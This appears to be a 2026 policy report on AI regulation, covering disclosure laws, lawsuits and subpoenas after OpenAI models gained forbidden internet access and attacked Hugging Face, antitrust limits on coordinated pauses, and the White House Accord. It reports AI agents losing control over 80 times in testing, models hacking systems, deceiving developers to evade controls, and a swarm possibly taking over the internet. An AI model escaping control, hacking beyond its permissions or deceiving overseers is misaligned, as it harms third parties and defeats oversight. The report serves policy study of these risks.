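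A legal deadline for reporting starts to run only when a company knows about a problem. OpenAI went public within two days of the alert on 19 July, faster than New York's 72-hour rule would require. But according to OpenAI's August account, an internal team had seen in late May that models were gaining forbidden internet access. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't understand the significance of what that team had seen. Counted from late May, disclosure took about eight weeks. A short deadline does little good if warnings don't reach the people responsible for reporting, and a company that monitors its models poorly will have less to report.

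SB 53's deadlines didn't apply to the attack on Hugging Face because it fell below the law's threshold. The act defines a critical safety incident to include a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and the attack injured nobody. The definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, now considers its narrow scope a mistake. New York and Illinois copied much of SB 53, so their laws may have the same gap. OpenAI itself later asked California to close the gap in SB 53, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported.

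### What the state attorneys general demanded

In August, 15 Republican attorneys general wrote to Altman, none of them from a state with a frontier AI law. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and her colleagues relied instead on consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, which they thought OpenAI might have broken. They demanded that the company protect whistleblowers and asked it to preserve 11 categories of records, including any staff complaints about its safeguards. They warned that a court could penalise OpenAI for failing to preserve the records. According to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*, they did not announce a lawsuit.

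Finally, they demanded that OpenAI immediately stop tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced attacks, until it could show that it ran them safely. This is understandable after such an incident, but it conflicts with the aims of SB 53 and the AI Act, under which developers are supposed to find out how dangerous their models are. A company that stopped these tests would know less about its models' hacking ability. Requiring safer test environments is probably a better remedy.

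### California's investigation and lawsuit

Bonta's office opened a formal investigation of the attack in September and served its subpoena at the end of the month, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the office was also monitoring whether the wider industry complied with state law.

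In November, the state sued. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies.

Much of the complaint's introduction is about withheld information. OpenAI had told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. California complains that OpenAI wouldn't give details of all these incidents, and answered the state's subpoenas mainly with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

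OpenAI told NPR that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it had engaged constructively with the state. It has a point about other companies, since Anthropic and Meta have both admitted that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. OpenAI had also started to publish reports of some incidents voluntarily, and NPR notes that the complaint draws on the company's own disclosures. If rivals conclude that disclosing failures leads to lawsuits, they may disclose less. But the state's grievance is largely that OpenAI disclosed too little, so the company could have weakened this part of the case by answering the subpoenas more fully.

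The state brought the case under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53 and probably suited the case better. SB 53 offers little beyond fines, while a nuisance case lets the state ask a court to order OpenAI to fix the hazard. Unfair competition law also covers misleading statements to customers, whether or not they appear in a safety framework. Its penalties, like those under California's training-data law, depend on how a court counts violations. At $2,500 per violation, OpenAI would owe $200,000 if the court counted 80 losses of control, but $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled customers.

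The lawsuit gives some support to Dickinson's argument that general law already applies to AI companies. It also shows the weakness of relying on general law, because the state acted four months after the attack and still didn't know the full extent of the problem.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

The European Commission published its first list of signatories to the Code on 1 August 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, complaining that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. None of the leading Chinese developers was on the list.

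| Company | Code of Practice, August 2025 | Future of Life Institute's overall safety grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | C+ |
| OpenAI | Signed | C |
| Google | Signed | C |
| Mistral | Signed | F |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | F |
| Meta | Refused | D+ |
| Z.ai | Not on the list | D− |
| Alibaba | Not on the list | D− |
| DeepSeek | Not on the list | F |

Whether a company signed the safety chapter is evidently a poor guide to how safe its practices are. Mistral and xAI both signed and got the lowest possible grade a year later, while Meta refused and did somewhat better. xAI's choice also suggests which duties companies find most burdensome. It has one of the worst safety records, yet it accepted the safety chapter and rejected the chapters on copyright and transparency, which could expose it to lawsuits over its training data. Within months, xAI was fighting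 California's training-data law in court.

Companies had reasons to sign besides agreeing with the Code. A signatory knows what the Commission expects of it, while Meta has to persuade the Commission that some other method is adequate. Signing also carried little risk at first, because the Commission couldn't fine anyone for another year.

### The first evidence on compliance in Europe

Outsiders can't see much of what the Code requires, since companies send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office. Researchers have therefore started with what is public. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched Hugging Face, where developers share models, datasets and small applications, for explicit references to the Act. The data ran until early September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine, although some of the documentation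 was up to three weeks newer.

Developers describe what they upload on pages called repository cards. Of more than 4.2 million cards, only 1,394 (0.033%) mentioned the Act. Two people labelled every match by hand and agreed 96% of the time. They discarded many false matches, often because "AIA", one of the search terms, is also the code for a language called Arosi.

Among the cards that mentioned the Act, 81% made a statement about compliance or responsibility, often in a sentence or two. Developers typically claimed to comply or told users that compliance was the users' responsibility. They rarely explained how they complied. One developer claimed an exemption by citing a computing threshold that appears only in the Commission's non-binding guidelines.

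The researchers also searched for discussions in which users reported violations, and found 15. The same person had started ten of them, and other users reported that person for spam in three. This suggests that regulators can't rely on volunteers to police the platform.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues point out that silence doesn't prove non-compliance. A developer can meet a documentation duty without naming the Act, or keep its legal documents elsewhere. Most uploads also come from people whom the duties for the most capable models will never affect, so the study reveals little about OpenAI or Google. It does include one clear case of a changed decision, in which the owner of the image generators Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 withdrew them partly to prepare for the Act.

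### Federal pressure in 2026

The United States government changed companies' behaviour more visibly than California or the EU did, without a new statute. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explained that President Trump's order of 2 June let developers choose whether to show the government their models early. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

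Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The description seems fair, because a company deciding whether to volunteer a model for testing knows that the government has already forced a rival's models off the market. Unlike a normal licensing law, however, the system does not set out what an applicant must prove, how long the decision may take or how to appeal.

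In October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic warned that the investigation could be expensive and force it to change how it designs its models. Like California's lawsuit, the investigation relies on a general power over unfair and deceptive practices.

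The September White House accord added voluntary promises on internal oversight and independent audits. Duball cites reporting by Semafor that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, circulated the first version before the president met the companies' leaders. So a company again supplied much of the text it would have to follow, this time with no penalty for breaking it. OpenAI's Lehane acknowledged that the companies would have to make the commitments more specific.

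As of early November, the Trump administration was also refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Officials have the same good reason as companies to keep test questions secret, but the danger of publishing the framework's rules, the participants' names or the number of models tested is less clear. Without these facts, a company can't check whether the government treats its rivals the same way, and the public can't tell whether the tests find anything.

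### Separating the effect of the law from other causes

The withdrawal of Anthropic's models shows that a government can change what a company releases when it is willing to block the product. The effect of the disclosure laws is much less certain. SB 53 has been in force for 11 months, the Commission has had the power to impose fines for only four, and the main duties in New York and Illinois haven't taken effect.

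The number of companies that had published safety frameworks was no higher in September 2026 than in 2025. SB 53 was unlikely to raise it much, because the law applies mainly to large developers that had already published a framework. Its main contribution was to make those frameworks enforceable, though nobody has yet tested this in court.

System cards may be better evidence. OpenAI published some cards late or not at all in 2025, but GPT-5.3-Codex, released after SB 53 took effect, had one at launch. This is only one model, and OpenAI had already been criticized for the earlier lapses. It would be more convincing to compare how punctual the cards were for every frontier release before and after January 2026, particularly if the comparison included developers below the law's revenue threshold. If those developers' cards became just as punctual, the law probably wasn't the cause.

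The attack on Hugging Face makes such comparisons harder. After July, OpenAI tightened its security, admitted outside assessors and asked for stricter rules, but it had reasons to do so even without a legal duty. Companies may also wait to change their practices until they know which laws will survive, and xAI's appeal against California's training-data law could still weaken similar duties. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California's current choices will also matter outside the state.

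Pollution control has a longer record. In the 1990s, 14 American states made factories study their use of toxic chemicals and write plans to reduce it, and most of these states let the factories choose their own goals. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear compared about 31,000 plants and found that those under such laws cut their toxic releases more than other plants did. The chemical industry's voluntary programme called for similar planning in the same decade, but King and Lenox found no sign that it helped. The two studies used different methods, but they suggest that a legal duty to plan can work where a voluntary programme doesn't, even if the company writes the plan.

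Both studies were possible because federal law made plants publicly report their emissions every year. There is no comparable public record for AI. From January 2027, California must publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents reported by companies, with the names removed. OpenAI had no duty to report the attack on Hugging Face, so the first summary may leave out the best-known incident of 2026.

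## Cooperation between rival companies and the limits set by competition law

Neither the American state laws nor the EU's AI Act requires AI companies to work together on safety. Rivals have cooperated to some extent voluntarily, mostly by telling each other about attacks on their models, but they have not agreed to slow down together. Several of their leaders now say they would like to, but in the United States an agreement between competitors to hold back products can be illegal whatever its purpose.

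### What members of the Frontier Model Forum share

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry body, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025, every member signed a voluntary agreement to share information about serious risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* gives three categories:

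- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in the training data
- threats, meaning attempts to break into models or tamper with them, and who might be behind them
- capabilities of concern, such as the ability to help make biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously

A trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on its rivals' models, so each member gains from hearing about it early. Even so, the Forum spent about a year working out with the companies' experts and lawyers what members could share. Only members receive the information, and at first they included neither xAI nor any Chinese developer.

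In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared the information covered by the agreement, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how often companies share information.

The update's examples also cover only flaws and safeguards, not dangerous capabilities. Members may have shared information about dangerous capabilities too, but a company that does so reveals to its rivals how advanced its models are. The Forum planned to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies.

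### Evidence that Chinese companies copy American models

On 6 April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, announced that they would use the Forum to share evidence of Chinese companies copying their models. The usual method is distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. OpenAI and Microsoft had accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of this in early 2025, and Anthropic accused three Chinese companies in February 2026, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). (FDD, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, is a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China.)

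The companies want to stop others from copying their models mainly for commercial reasons, since the copies are often cheaper than the originals or free. Stopping the copying may also benefit the public, because a copy can have the original's abilities without its safeguards.

This kind of sharing has legal risks. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC, which both enforce competition law, said companies were unlikely to break it by exchanging information about cyber threats, but made an exception for information that could reveal prices or other business details. To show that a customer is copying its model, a developer may have to disclose who bought access and how much they used. FDD thinks this exception has made AI companies cautious. In July 2025, the Trump administration proposed a government-led centre for sharing information about threats to AI, but in February 2026 an official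 said there was no timetable for setting it up.

### Testing each other's models

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Each relaxed some of its safeguards so that the other's tests would work. They published their findings that August. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude made few factual errors in some tests but refused to answer up to 70% of the questions.

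Companies usually publish only their own tests of their own models, so this was a useful check. But both companies had already released the models, and outside researchers could have run many of the same tests. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the companies may have avoided unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention. That is possible, but each company also had a good commercial reason not to show its main competitor what it would release next.

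### Common technical standards

Rivals have quickly adopted common standards that helped them sell products. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to other software. OpenAI and Google had adopted it by the following spring.

Work on safety standards has moved more slowly. The Forum has used its agreement to write guidance on questions that could come from either a student or a terrorist, and to build datasets for testing how models answer them. In February, it hoped to say more about this work later in the year.

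Companies can also use standards to exclude competitors. In 1980, American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of the national electrical code. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the plastic industry could sue over this. Frontier developers could similarly agree on a safety test that only their own kind of model can pass.

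### Whether companies cooperate mainly to protect themselves

| What rivals could share or agree on | Who gains most | What a company gives up | What companies have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs that someone is copying their models | The companies | Little | Announced it in April 2026 |
| Ways past a model's safeguards | The companies and the public | Little | Shared them through the Forum |
| Dangerous capabilities | The public | Secrecy about how advanced it is | Agreed to share them, but given no public examples |
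| Tests of unreleased models by a rival | The public | Secrecy, and perhaps its reputation | Tested only released models |
| Slower development | The public | Revenue, and perhaps its lead | Reached no agreement |

Companies evidently cooperate most where they give up little and protect their own business, which fits the cost view. But the legal risk is also greatest at the bottom of the table, so fear of being sued could also explain the pattern.

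Two cases suggest that self-interest matters more than the law, at least for sharing information. Three fierce rivals shared evidence of copying even though doing so carried some legal risk. Sharing reports of accidents and near misses should carry less risk, because companies needn't mention prices or release dates. Yet the Frontier Model Forum's agreement doesn't list incidents as a category, although its *FMF Information Sharing* page does list a May 2026 paper on the subject. A joint slowdown is different, because the legal obstacle is much larger.

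### What American competition law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a federal law from 1890, bans every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints.

Section 1 also requires an agreement, so a company that delays a model on its own doesn't violate it, even if its rivals see the delay and decide to do the same.

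Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are per se illegal, meaning that courts condemn them without considering the companies' reasons. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits for competition against their harms.

OpenAI and Google would lose in court if they agreed to charge the same price, even if they could prove that the price was fair. If they instead built a shared test of whether a model can help someone make a virus, a court would apply the rule of reason and probably allow it.

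Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses, and any one of the companies involved may have to pay the whole amount. Executives can go to prison for clear violations such as price fixing.

### Why the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence

In the 1970s, the National Society of Professional Engineers had an ethics rule that stopped members from competing on price by barring them from discussing fees until the client had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the society argued that without the rule, clients would pick the cheapest bidder, who would cut corners and produce dangerous buildings and bridges.

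In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that price competition would make engineering unsafe, calling it a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court didn't decide whether cheap engineering was safe, because it held that Congress had already chosen competition and that courts applying the rule of reason consider only whether an agreement helps or harms competition. A defendant therefore can't win by arguing that competition itself is harmful. An industry that believes this has to ask Congress for an exception.

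The ruling allows some arguments about safety, because the Court accepted that ethical rules can sometimes promote competition. AI developers could argue that a shared safety test helps customers compare models, which makes the market work better. They couldn't rely on the argument that the public would be safer with fewer new models.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a court might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. The second reason seems weak, since a bridge collapse can also kill people who never hired the engineer. The scale of the possible harm is a better reason to treat AI differently, but a company would be taking a large risk by relying on it.

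### How the law applies to a coordinated pause

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed the most developed scheme for a coordinated pause. Under it, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails a test, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. Researchers then investigate the danger and look for safeguards, and the developers resume work once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

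Alaga and Schuett describe several versions of a coordinated pause. Felstead argues that stronger commitments carry more legal risk. The table also includes his suggestion of a pause required by statute.

| Version | What each developer commits to | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Nothing, though the public may press it to stop | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | A separate contract with an auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses | Moderate |
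| Pausing agreement | A promise to its rivals that it will stop | High, because a court may see a plain limit on output |
| Pause required by statute | Obeying the law | Very low |

When AI developers use a shared auditor, their separate contracts with it together have much the same effect as a direct agreement, even though no developer signs anything with a rival. If one company's model fails, the auditor stops the others' work too. A federal appeals court considered this structure in 2015, when it upheld a ruling that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy among book publishers, although each publisher had signed its own contract with Apple.

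A promise that one company makes alone can also turn into an agreement with a rival. In its charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before it did. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but Felstead points out that the other project would presumably have to accept its help, and the two companies would then have agreed that one would leave the market. The charter is vague about when the promise would apply, so this may never matter.

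### Why the features that make a pause work also prove an agreement

Suppose three developers want to pause training. Each needs a firm promise from the other two, or it will suspect that they haven't stopped. Each also needs prompt notice when a rival's model fails a test, so that it knows when to stop. Someone has to inspect the data centres, and anyone caught cheating has to face a penalty.

Plaintiffs in a price-fixing case often have to infer promises, messages, monitoring and punishment from fragments of evidence. Developers that set up a reliable pause would have put all of these in writing. If they left these elements out to protect themselves legally, the pause would be voluntary, and no company could be confident that its rivals had stopped.

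A safety pause resembles a cartel because the companies in it are also tempted to cheat in secret. In 1964, the economist George Stigler argued that this temptation makes cartels hard to sustain, so a lasting cartel has to be able to catch members who cheat. Companies that agree to a pause likewise need a way to detect violations.

A court also couldn't easily tell the two apart by looking at who profits. A pause would cost developers some sales, but it would save them billions of dollars on their next training runs and let them sell their current models for longer. The company with the best current model might make more money with a pause than without one.

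### How much legal doubt deters companies

Felstead argues that companies avoid even lawful cooperation because they fear being investigated or sued. Anthropic has said that clearer competition law would help determine whether and how AI companies can work together on safety standards.

Suppose four developers pause for three months, and customers later persuade a court that the delay cost them $2 billion. The court would triple the damages to $6 billion and could make any one developer pay all of it. A developer that saw a 5% chance of having to pay the full amount would face an expected loss of $300 million, plus years of legal fees. If each week of delay costs it $50 million, as in the earlier example of the safety test, the pause itself costs $650 million. The legal risk is smaller than that, but large enough to change some decisions.

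Felstead suggests several remedies:

- Congress could extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, under which courts judge joint research by the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. In the example, this would cut the expected damages from $300 million to $100 million. But the act doesn't currently cover agreements that restrict output.
- Congress could copy the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts the sharing of information about cyber threats from competition law.
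- The Justice Department and the FTC could issue new guidelines that explain when they would apply the rule of reason to safety work.
- Companies could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to challenge a particular plan.

He thinks the cleanest solution is a statute requiring developers to pause at set thresholds, because obeying the law isn't a conspiracy, but he also considers it the least likely solution in the near term. Rivals that can't agree among themselves to slow down can still lobby Congress together for such a statute, because American law protects joint lobbying even for laws that would restrict competition.

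### The case that the exemption is a ruse

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they can slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Some senators had already tried to add such an exemption for AI to the annual defence bill, as *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request a "ruse" and proposes a way to organise safety talks until the federal government takes the lead.

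There are good reasons to be suspicious of a broad exemption from competition law. Companies could use it to discuss release dates, prices and computing budgets in the name of safety, or to agree to a pace that suits the leaders. They also already have lawful ways to cooperate. Evan Miller of the law firm V&E argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

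The response to a 2023 open letter also suggests that competition law isn't the main obstacle. The Future of Life Institute asked developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no developer paused, even though any of them could have stopped alone without violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act. They were apparently more worried about falling behind their rivals than about legal risk.

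Felstead could still be right, because a company that won't stop alone might stop if others did, and the law makes that hard to arrange. He also opposes a general exemption and wants narrow protection, with conditions to prevent ordinary collusion. So he and the critics disagree more about whether companies need help than about whether that help should be limited.

Business review letters offer a way to test the companies' sincerity. A developer that wants only a safety agreement can submit a written proposal to the Justice Department with no commercial terms. The department can move quickly, as it did during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it promised to answer some requests within seven days and cleared six drug companies to share information about manufacturing antibody treatments. But AI companies would probably find clearance for a pause harder to get, because it would reduce output, while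 the drug companies were trying to increase it. A letter also wouldn't stop state attorneys general or customers from suing.

### Where the federal inquiry stands

For 24 years, federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors described some kinds of cooperation as safe from challenge in most cases. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew them in December 2024 without replacing them. In February 2026, the two agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance and accepted comments until 24 April. The Justice Department listed algorithmic pricing and data sharing among the possible topics but didn't mention AI safety, although Felstead reports that several of the comments did.

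The agencies don't appear to have published new guidance by mid-November, when competition lawyers were still asking for it. A senior American official has said enforcers need to hear more about possible safety collaborations before they can judge them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, seems more open to guidance than to an exemption. He opposed the withdrawal of the old guidelines and later said the withdrawal had left millions of businesses "in the dark". But on 15 September, he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek an exemption while lobbying for new regulations. He called this his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

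Ferguson's concern is reasonable, since a company that got both a law and an antitrust exemption would help write the rules and also agree with its rivals on how to respond to them. But the two requests can be consistent, because companies might need to coordinate until Congress passes a law. An exemption that expired when the law took effect would address part of his concern.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) surveyed its panel of competition specialists in November. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance would help. One wanted prompt replies to requests for review letters. Another warned that if officials accepted safety as an excuse for reducing competition, they would soon have to accept other social goals too, and doubted that the engineers' case allows this. At least one was willing to consider an exemption for explicit coordination. The Chamber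 is a business lobby that chose the panel and didn't say how many people answered, so the survey is more useful for understanding the arguments than for judging how common each view is.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

By June 2026, Anthropic had written that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers did so in a way it could verify. It wanted several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. An exemption from American competition law wouldn't be enough to allow this, because companies abroad would still have to obey their own countries' competition laws.

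On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This is more modest than asking for a slowdown, since the tools would allow governments and companies to slow down later.

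Amodei took up the employees' phrase in September. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of more powerful ones. He now thought researchers could make AI much safer with an extra year or two. He argued for acting soon because AI was speeding up its own development, and because a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

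Under his three-step plan, companies would accept embedded evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He acknowledged that some of the coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" and need government support. Axios later reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had joined Altman and Musk in backing the call.

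By November, Amodei was concentrating on legislation. He proposed legal requirements for risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, along with limits on how fast AI could build its own successors. He suggested, for example, that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one. He still considered a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

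Having Congress set the waiting period largely avoids the problem with competition law, because Anthropic and OpenAI can both observe it without promising each other anything, but it also makes the plan depend on Congress.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name that Trump now prefers for AI. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

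The main text takes up one page. Each company promises four layers of control, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026):

- internal controls that monitor what models can do during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
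- an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. They wrote that it "may make sense" to turn the measures into law over time.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", so nobody can enforce it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, confirms that it creates no new regulatory requirements. It appears to set no deadline and, unlike the Illinois law, doesn't seem to require a company to publish what its auditor finds. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump.

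The Accord also contains no limit on the pace of development, although Amodei's call for one had prompted much of the debate. The signatories instead declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This wording makes the Accord fairly safe under competition law, because each company promises to control its own models without promising to delay or withhold any of them.

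The regular meetings need more care, because Trump's signature wouldn't protect the companies if they discussed release dates there. In 1940, the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that said federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to support petrol prices. It held that officials couldn't grant immunity that Congress hadn't authorised.

### Which statements commit anyone to anything

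| Event in 2026 | What it commits a company to |
|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Nothing |
| Amodei's September proposal | Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, and has begun to |
| Support from Altman, Musk and Hassabis | Nothing on pace; Altman also promised evaluators, later on narrower terms |
| White House Accord, September | Four layers of control, with no penalty for breaking the promise |
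| Amodei's November proposal | Nothing unless Congress acts |
| Training delays at OpenAI and Anthropic | A real sacrifice, but each company can end its own delay at any time |

None of these requires a company to slow down alongside a rival. The training delays are the strongest evidence that leaders mean what they say, because delays cost their companies money. Competition law also doesn't prohibit such delays, as long as each company decides on them independently.

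Karpf objected in September that Amodei was asking the public to trust the AI industry to regulate itself. He thought that all the proposals would benefit Anthropic and that the company would revise them once they got in its way. He pointed out that banks accept supervisors on their premises because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that threat, he expected AI evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He also cited an argument by Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, that the agency could do much more with its existing powers.

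Anthropic has since kept the right to redact its evaluators' reports, which gives Karpf some support. But his charge of self-regulation fits the Accord, signed 12 days after he wrote, better than Amodei's November plan, which would let the government block risky training at Anthropic too.

Karpf added that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public, and Anthropic went ahead in November. Altman said that OpenAI would postpone its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". But according to Basu, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so the postponement needn't leave it with less money to spend on its next model.
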